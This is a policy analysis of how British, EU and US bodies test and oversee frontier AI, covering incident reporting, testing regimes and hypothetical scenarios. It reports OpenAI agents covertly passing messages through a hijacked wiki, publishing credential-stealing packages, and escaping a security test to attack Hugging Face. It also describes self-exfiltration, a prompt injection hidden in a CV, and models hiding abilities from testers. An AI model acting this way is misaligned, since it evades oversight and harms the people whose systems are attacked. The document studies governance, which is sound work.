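On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on serious risks such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would work with the defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on what advanced models could contribute to military or dangerous science. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, including on how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

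Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new focus matched what the public expected of such an organisation. He said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and its work on AI assurance, which checks that systems are safe and work as intended. He also mentioned the danger that models might cause harm without human direction, so the institute's idea of security covers more than deliberate attacks.

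Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's original promise, quoted in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the institute would explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the newspaper it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. He warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

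The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the AI Security Institute's security work. Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would clear frontier models for military use before they were ready. Hackers can exploit weaknesses in such models, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. She wanted the government to insulate evaluators from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

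The conflict of interest Khlaaf describes does not depend on the Anthropic agreement, which a different government unit made. An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason not to offend that company, though Khlaaf cited no test that a partnership had distorted.

The objection about bias is weaker in one respect, because several regulators can punish discrimination and the institute never could. A narrower remit also keeps everyday complaints from competing with work on rare catastrophes. But neither of the programmes Kyle named can order a bank or an employer to stop using a biased model. Regulators also lost a possible source of technical evidence about bias in the general models that many products depend on.

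### How a finding reaches someone who can act

When the institute finds something dangerous in an unreleased model, it tells the developer, which can retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the launch. The institute can also brief ministers, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence. A minister can press the company to wait but cannot order it to. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access before release, or guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

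The institute does not need permission to test a published open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. By the time the institute tests it, however, people may have copied the model so widely that the developer can no longer withdraw it.

In late November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The directors also said there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would work on much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which recounts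 Politico's reporting.

Burnham published the letter on 30 November, the day he gave evidence to a committee of senior MPs. He announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and had already questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their research (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The warning had reached the most senior person in government, but he had no legal power to act on it against a developer and could only ask the companies to be transparent and work with the institute.

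### A biased lending model

Suppose a bank buys a model to decide who gets a loan. Among 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups with equally good repayment records, the model approves 700 from one and 560 from the other. This can happen even if the model was given no data on ethnicity, because postcodes or shopping habits can stand in for it. Under the Equality Act 2010, it can be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the bank can show that the method is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

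An applicant can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If a machine made the whole decision, the applicant can also ask for a person to review it. The FCA can demand the bank's records, require an independent expert to examine them, restrict the bank's lending and make it compensate customers. The ICO can audit the system and order the bank to stop using personal data in this way. The equality commission can investigate discrimination, and a court can award damages.

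Regulators therefore have ample power to stop the bank, but they may not discover the problem. Each applicant sees one refusal and may not know AI was involved. Someone would have to compare the two groups to find the 140 missing approvals, and banks often do not record ethnicity. The remedies also apply mainly to the bank. If ten other lenders bought the same model, each would have to replace it or persuade the supplier to fix it. The Joint Committee complained that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to their customers in this way.

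The AI Security Institute would probably not be involved, because bias is outside its focus. The harm is serious, but regulators can correct it without an emergency response, and financial compensation can make up for much of it.

### A model that helps with a cyber-attack

Suppose an American company lets the institute test a new general-purpose model. The testers find that, with little guidance, the model can break into a computer network like those many hospitals use. They tell the company and the NCSC. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, or offer the full version only to security specialists. The NCSC can warn hospitals and help them fix the weaknesses the model exploits. If the company decides its safeguards are good enough and the institute disagrees, nobody in Britain can order it to change them or delay the release.

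After release, the ICO could still investigate how the company handled personal data, and the CMA could act on misleading advertising. Neither could use those powers to make the company remove the model's hacking ability.

If a criminal then used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, many more bodies could act. The hospital would have to restore its systems and keep patients safe, with technical help from the NCSC. Police and the National Crime Agency would look for the attacker. If the attack exposed personal data and put people at risk, the hospital would have to tell the ICO within 72 hours. The health department could also order the hospital to improve its security. If the attack were severe, the department would lead the government's response, and ministers would meet in COBR, the crisis committee. Nearly all of these powers apply to the attacker or the victim, so the model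 could remain on sale throughout.

In November 2026, a cyber-attack disrupted systems and payments at the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK. Part of that rise could be due to victims becoming quicker to suspect AI.

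Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, an expert review at the department and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he promised to pass, would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill did not cover government services like the one the attack had just disrupted, but ministers offered an amendment committing them to review that omission.

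### Risk planning and emergency powers

The public National Risk Register of 2023 classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that can make other dangers worse. A 2025 government analysis of chronic risks kept AI in that category. The 2023 register also contained emergency scenarios for cyber-attacks on services such as health care and banking, so planners could treat an AI-assisted attack on hospitals as a worse version of a familiar event. An AI system that spread across many networks without human direction would fit those scenarios less well. It would also be unclear which ministry should take charge under the lead department model that Britain uses for pandemics. Pandemic planners in 2019 wrongly assumed that any serious new disease would behave like influenza, which is a reason to write a separate scenario for such a system.

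The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broad temporary powers in an emergency. They can use these powers if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to health services, energy, money or communications, and if ordinary law might not be enough. A large cyber-attack could meet this test whether or not it involved AI. Emergency regulations last up to 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven.

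Ministers did not use these emergency powers even during Covid-19. The powers might let them give orders to British networks and data centres, but it would be much harder to compel a foreign developer, such as one in California, to withdraw a model. Ministers could not use them to recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The argument over an AI bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the bill was repeatedly delayed. In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2025, a witness quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" and expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. That October, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions. The minister replied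 by describing the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

The 2023 approach still has defenders. Lord Harper, who served in the government that introduced it, told the Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply the principles and that he did not want a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The ICO told the Joint Committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026).

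On 14 September the Joint Committee called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. Riskier systems would face stricter duties, some would need approval before use, and Parliament would ban the most dangerous uses. The regulator would monitor harms, set codes of practice, receive complaints and punish companies that broke the rules. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, added that the regulator could test systems before sale and withdraw risky ones, but warned that one body covering every sector might lack the specialist knowledge to understand uses as different as health care and legal services.

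In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed new legislation on the safety and security of advanced AI. Under the proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

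A separate regulator would let the institute remain a scientific adviser. The institute depends on scarce experts and on companies' cooperation, and companies might show its staff less if those staff could also punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as already "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. But separation would add another handover, from the institute to the regulator, so a bill would have to specify what the regulator must do with the institute's findings. One model is the presumption in favour of FEMA's findings in American reactor licensing.

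The evidence is stronger for a regulator of frontier models than for one that takes over every use of AI. The FCA can already stop a biased lending system, and moving that work to a new body would separate it from people who understand lending. No British body can stop the release of a model that gives serious help with cyber-attacks. The gaps in recruitment, policing and central government also need to be filled, but Parliament could do that by extending the duties of existing regulators.

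A frontier regulator would have limited reach, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could ban a company from offering a model to British customers, but that would not prevent training abroad or an attack from another country. The power to pause training would mainly affect work done in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's research in London.

The government missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the Joint Committee and replied later that month. The Society for Computers & Law reported that the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for the institute, and said it would keep the existing framework under review. Within days of the reply, Burnham became much more vocal about AI. The Financial Times described AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July, according to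 The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. After the attack on the benefits department and the institute's letter, he promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

His plans included £500 million from the latest budget for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting public services. He also wanted an international "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they managed risks. British law did not yet require frontier developers to make such reports or undergo such checks.

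## AI in the European Union: a central office and national authorities

The AI Act of 2024 divides supervision of AI in the European Union between the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and authorities in each member country. Under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to withdraw a dangerous AI model from the market, whereas British ministers can only ask a developer to hold one back.

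The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. A system is something people can use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and it may contain a general-purpose model. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the draft law at first covered only systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added rules on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

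| Subject | Supervisor since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office |
| Systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Most other systems | National authorities |
| Systems solely for military, defence or national security use | None under the Act |

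### Systemic risk as a legal class

Developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that come from the most capable models and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A risk can qualify because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, or because the model reaches so much of the EU market. The definition therefore covers more than catastrophic risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which concentrates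 on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

A model enters the class if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass that figure in about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk.

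Computing power is easy to count but measures danger poorly, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Commission can therefore place a model below the threshold in the class, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Under SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024), it must consider factors including the model's size, training data, computation used, abilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold, which is under review, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

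### New powers and later deadlines

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

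Accounts differ on the date and legal form of the requests. Mondaq gives 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Companies may decline to answer a simple request about AI systems, but the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request about models, so these requests were probably binding despite the title.

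A second law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the division of supervision just before the new powers took effect. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and for systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities kept several fields that already have specialist supervisors, including medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts, unless the system is part of one of those platforms or search engines. For the systems it took over, the AI Office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate.

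The Omnibus also delayed most duties for "high-risk" systems. Systems used in fields such as hiring, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. Systems that are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee compliance were late. For the next year, the central office can enforce its rules on models, but national authorities cannot yet enforce many of the rules on systems.

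### Two duties to report serious incidents

Article 55 requires reports about models, and Article 73 requires reports about high-risk systems.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The company that provides a high-risk system |
| What counts | "Serious incidents", under a definition written for systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
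| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office if it supervises the system |
| How fast | "Without undue delay" | Within 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases |

The European Commission's *Article 73* allows a company to send an incomplete report and finish it later. It requires the national authority to act within seven days and to notify the Commission immediately, even if the authority has not yet acted. The Omnibus delayed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

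Article 55 sets no fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept some, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has published a reporting form and said that submitting it is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

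### What OpenAI reported

Four incidents in 2026 involved OpenAI's agents, models that use computers to carry out tasks with little supervision. LawAI discusses three of them, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* covers the fourth.

| Incident | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| In the spring, agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another | Yes, but the Commission would not disclose when |
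| In May, agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal passwords and other credentials | No |
| In June, a breach exposed an Australian government health portal | OpenAI has not said |
| In July, agents escaped a security test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Yes |

Read literally, the AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. LawAI found no public sign of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property, which for AI systems appears to mean physical objects. Legislators never adapted the definition of "serious incident" when they extended the Act to models, so a model could break into a company's computers without causing one.

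The Commission has tried to close this gap through guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model or its physical infrastructure as a serious incident. One example is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also covers serious breaches to which a model contributed indirectly. This reading fits the purpose of the reports, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

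It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released. The duties generally apply once a company places a model on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that the Act covered the attack because agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. On that argument, the duty might not have applied to an attack by the unreleased model alone.

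The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives some support to a broader reading. It explains that a model can count as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk.

LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. That is plausible, though OpenAI did report the wiki incident, which also seems to have caused no physical harm. In both cases, the AI Office depended on the company's own view of its duty to report. The reports it receives may also lack enough detail. According to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office found insufficient the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily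 disclosed about their summer incidents. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to those incidents.

LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that the reporting duty covers attacks by models. It also wants the duty to cover near misses that reveal a materially greater danger, as the Davis-Besse valve failure did before Three Mile Island. LawAI also proposes rewarding companies that report, possibly with protection from penalties, as in aviation. Protecting the report itself is reasonable, but a company that ignored basic precautions should not escape punishment just because it reported what happened. American states' own reporting duties have similar gaps.

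### From a hiring tool to a cyber-attack

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁵ operations and releases it in Europe. The company answers to the AI Office for the model. In January 2028 a Spanish software firm begins selling a tool that uses the model to rank job applicants. The firm is responsible for the tool, but normally not for the model it builds on. It must manage risks such as bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. If it had started selling the tool before December 2027, those duties would apply only after the design changed significantly, unless the tool was for use by public authorities.

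A Portuguese employer then discovers that the tool unlawfully rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. If this is a serious incident, the Spanish firm must tell Portugal's AI authority within 15 days. The authority informs the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. It can require the firm to correct or withdraw the tool. If the cause lies in the model and the American company will not provide the necessary information, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Only the AI Office can require changes to the model, which other hiring tools may also use.

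If the American company had built the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool and receive the report. The Office would then have to inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative was based, which might be Ireland. A Portuguese authority that suspected a breach could ask the AI Office to act, but might wait four months to learn whether it would. Portuguese authorities would supervise the employer in either case.

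Suppose hospitals in three countries use the Spanish firm's tool to recruit nurses. An attacker hides instructions in a CV, the model follows them, and the attack spreads from the recruitment system until it shuts down the hospitals' computers. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, large hospitals must warn their national cyber authority or response team within 24 hours. These teams help the hospitals recover, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports cooperation between countries. Neither the teams nor ENISA can recall the tool or the model. NIS2 does not require them to tell the AI Office that a model was involved, and they may not know this in the first days.

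The Spanish firm must report to the national AI authorities within two days if the disruption is both serious and irreversible. If the hospitals recover after a week, the firm could argue that the disruption was reversible. A patient's death would require a report within ten days. The American company must report to the AI Office without undue delay, but it may not learn quickly that an attacker used its model. It can also argue that the disruption was reversible. The AI Office, which can have the model changed, may therefore be among the last to receive a report.

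### Central expertise and local knowledge

A central office makes sense for general-purpose models because companies sell the same model across the EU, and few specialists can test one well. Twenty-seven authorities would compete for those specialists and might reach conflicting conclusions. A national regulator can also delay enforcement for other countries. Ireland's data protection authority leads supervision of many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there, and other countries' authorities have complained that it acts too slowly.

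National authorities are better placed to judge most uses of AI. Someone investigating the hiring tool needs to read Portuguese job applications, know Portuguese employment law and talk to the people it rejected. The exceptions in the Omnibus are based on the same reasoning.

The case for transferring some systems to the AI Office is that a fault may lie partly in the model and partly in the product around it, and one investigator can examine both if the same company made them. But the transfer also gives a few specialists more everyday work, such as complaints about chatbots and recruitment tools, which could crowd out work on catastrophic risks, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget process.

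The office also has a form of dual mandate, because it both enforces the Act and runs programmes to encourage AI innovation. It reported on both at an advisory meeting in November 2026 (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This conflict is weaker than Japan's before Fukushima, and no public evidence yet shows that it has changed an enforcement decision.

Expertise is also of limited use without access to the models. In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested. OpenAI had offered access to a different model, but the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another department would receive it (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*). Since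 August the AI Office has been able to demand access to models on the EU market, which the British institute cannot do. Developers can still choose whether to show the AI Office a model they have not released in the EU.

### Why national security stays outside

Under the EU's founding treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act therefore excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company supplies them. The legislators also considered international law a more suitable framework for AI in warfare. A company that sells the same system to an army and to civilian employers must still follow the Act for the civilian use.

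The boundary is less clear for commercial models. Systemic risk includes threats to public security, so the AI Office has to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. It can test the model's capabilities, but it has no intelligence service to tell it whether anyone is planning to do either. Britain's institute can consult GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, while the AI Office has to rely on member countries to share what their agencies know. EU law lets those countries withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

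## AI in the US federal government: standards agency and security agencies

No US federal law makes an agency responsible for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump gave security agencies a leading role in a new testing process, which is also voluntary. Ten days later the government used export controls to make a leading developer withdraw two models.

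### A testing centre in the Commerce Department

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain created its counterpart. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on risks it could demonstrate, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and to compare American models with foreign ones. Britain had turned its institute towards security in February 2025.

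CAISI has no power to require developers to submit models for evaluation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service report *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not cover other leading developers. By mid-2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

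CAISI's best-known public reports concern models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. A business choosing a model could use that result. The centre's tests of unreleased American models mainly help the developer, which can fix a weakness before launch or decide that it doesn't matter.

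### Agencies that enforce ordinary law

As in Britain, existing agencies deal with most everyday harms from AI. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that use AI, and the road safety agency can recall cars with faulty driving software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Staff had followed, searched and publicly accused innocent people. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The FTC has also made companies delete models they had trained on improperly obtained data.

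On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which CAISI cannot. But companies don't have to notify the FTC before launching a model, and the law it enforces is about harm to consumers, so a model's ability to break into computer networks does not in itself violate that law.

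Enforcement against bias has weakened. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which concern indirect discrimination like that in the British lending example. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they may never discover the pattern unless an agency demands the records.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used emergency industrial powers to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

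The aims in Section 1 are to encourage AI innovation, strengthen computer systems against attack and protect American technology from theft. The section also rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 covers the defence of computer systems.

| Task in section 2 | Lead | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
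| Do the same for the military's own systems | Defense Department | 2 July |
| Issue binding cyber-defence instructions to civilian agencies; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities obtain AI tools | CISA, the civilian cyber agency in Homeland Security | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | 2 July |
| Look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to find vulnerabilities | White House budget office | 2 July |
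| Widen the hiring of cyber-security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

The clearinghouse could reduce the duplicate reports that software maintainers receive when many companies use capable AI models to find flaws. If ten companies each scan the same free software library and find the same 200 flaws, the volunteers who maintain it receive 2,000 reports. A clearinghouse could divide the scanning among the companies, check which flaws are real and tell the volunteers which to fix first.

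One weakness of the order is that it relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for 2027, and warned that a central store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a line-by-line commentary on the order by the Washington research group CNAS, reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and that Trump's budget proposal would cut its funding by another $707 million. Vivek Chilukuri, who runs CNAS's technology programme, doubted that many rural hospitals could use the new tools, since they had barely adopted the security practices of ten years ago.

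Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA and White House officials. The Commerce Department, through NIST, only has to be consulted on the process, and the order does not mention CAISI.

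Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would together choose these partners, who could use their early access to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave officials three days would still comply with the order. CNAS noted that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly persuaded the president to withdraw that draft at the last moment because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China.

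Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which became important sooner than most readers probably expected.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the agencies give each model 100 hacking exercises and set the threshold for further examination at 60 solved. Two models pass it in the first year and 20 in the second, some of them from small companies. If the NSA keeps the threshold at 60, the agencies have ten times as many models to examine. If it raises the threshold to 90, perhaps only two models qualify, and the agencies don't have to examine the other 18, which would have counted as dangerous a year earlier. Whether that is safe depends on how many hospitals and utilities have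 repaired their systems in the meantime.

James Sanders of CNAS described this trade-off and noted that a classified process lets officials choose either course without explaining why. That gives them useful flexibility, but outsiders have to trust that they chose for good reasons. That trust may be misplaced. The nuclear regulator, for example, left some weapons out of its secret design basis threat after the industry objected.

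The NSA has strengths for this work because its staff know how real attackers break into networks and can learn from secret intelligence which weaknesses foreign governments are already exploiting. A civilian tester might not recognise that a model had rediscovered a technique used by a hostile state.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may gain from a software flaw that stays secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June calls on security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agency that judges how dangerous a model is would therefore also belong to an important group of the model's customers. No public evidence shows that either interest has distorted a test, but such evidence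 would be hard to find because the process is classified.

Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, worried that putting an intelligence agency in charge would discourage allies from adopting American AI. He could not see why CAISI, given its experience, was not at least sharing the lead.

Developers can also decline to take part, or dispute the NSA's view that a model is covered. The order provides no way to settle such a dispute. It also does not address models that a company uses only internally. Sanders thought this gap might encourage companies to keep more of their most capable models in-house, where the models can speed up research without outside review.

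### Secret tests and public evidence

CAISI announced new testing agreements shortly before Trump signed the order. A person familiar with the matter told Axios for *AI+ Government* (2026) that officials had instructed CAISI to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its policy. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. According to press reports, officials had also directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models.

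Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about those reports on 26 June. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. He argued that open results help researchers build on one another's work. He also cited the DeepSeek evaluations, in which CAISI warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. A White House spokesperson told Axios more generally that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. The Commerce Department declined to discuss CAISI's absence from the order.

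Testers have good reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A report describing how a model broke into a certain kind of hospital network could help an attacker. If the exercises were published, developers could train a model on them, which would raise its score without improving its general ability, or they could teach it to hide an ability from the testers. If developers knew the exact threshold, they might design models to score just below it.

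These reasons apply mostly to the exercises and the details of successful attacks. As Sanders noted, evaluators often keep their questions secret but still publish their methods and results, including for cyber risks. CAISI could report that a model completed 70 of 100 network break-in exercises without publishing the exercises. Even that score might help criminals choose a model, so it would be sensible for CAISI to wait until the developer had added safeguards before publishing it.

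Public test results are valuable partly because developers have mixed motives. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that AI companies had good reasons to raise the alarm about their models but also an economic incentive to boast about what the models could do. Customers, state legislators and foreign governments cannot easily judge such warnings. Independent tests would help, but if the results were secret, only the officials allowed to read them would benefit.

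### Risks outside the cyber test

The order defines a covered frontier model solely by its cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI can examine biological risks under its own agreements, but its findings have no formal role in the new process.

Loss of control is harder to assign. A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do when asked, but not whether it might break into a system that nobody told it to touch. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that the two are separate. A hacking test is still relevant because an agent that cannot break into computers is easier to contain, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they ignore their instructions.

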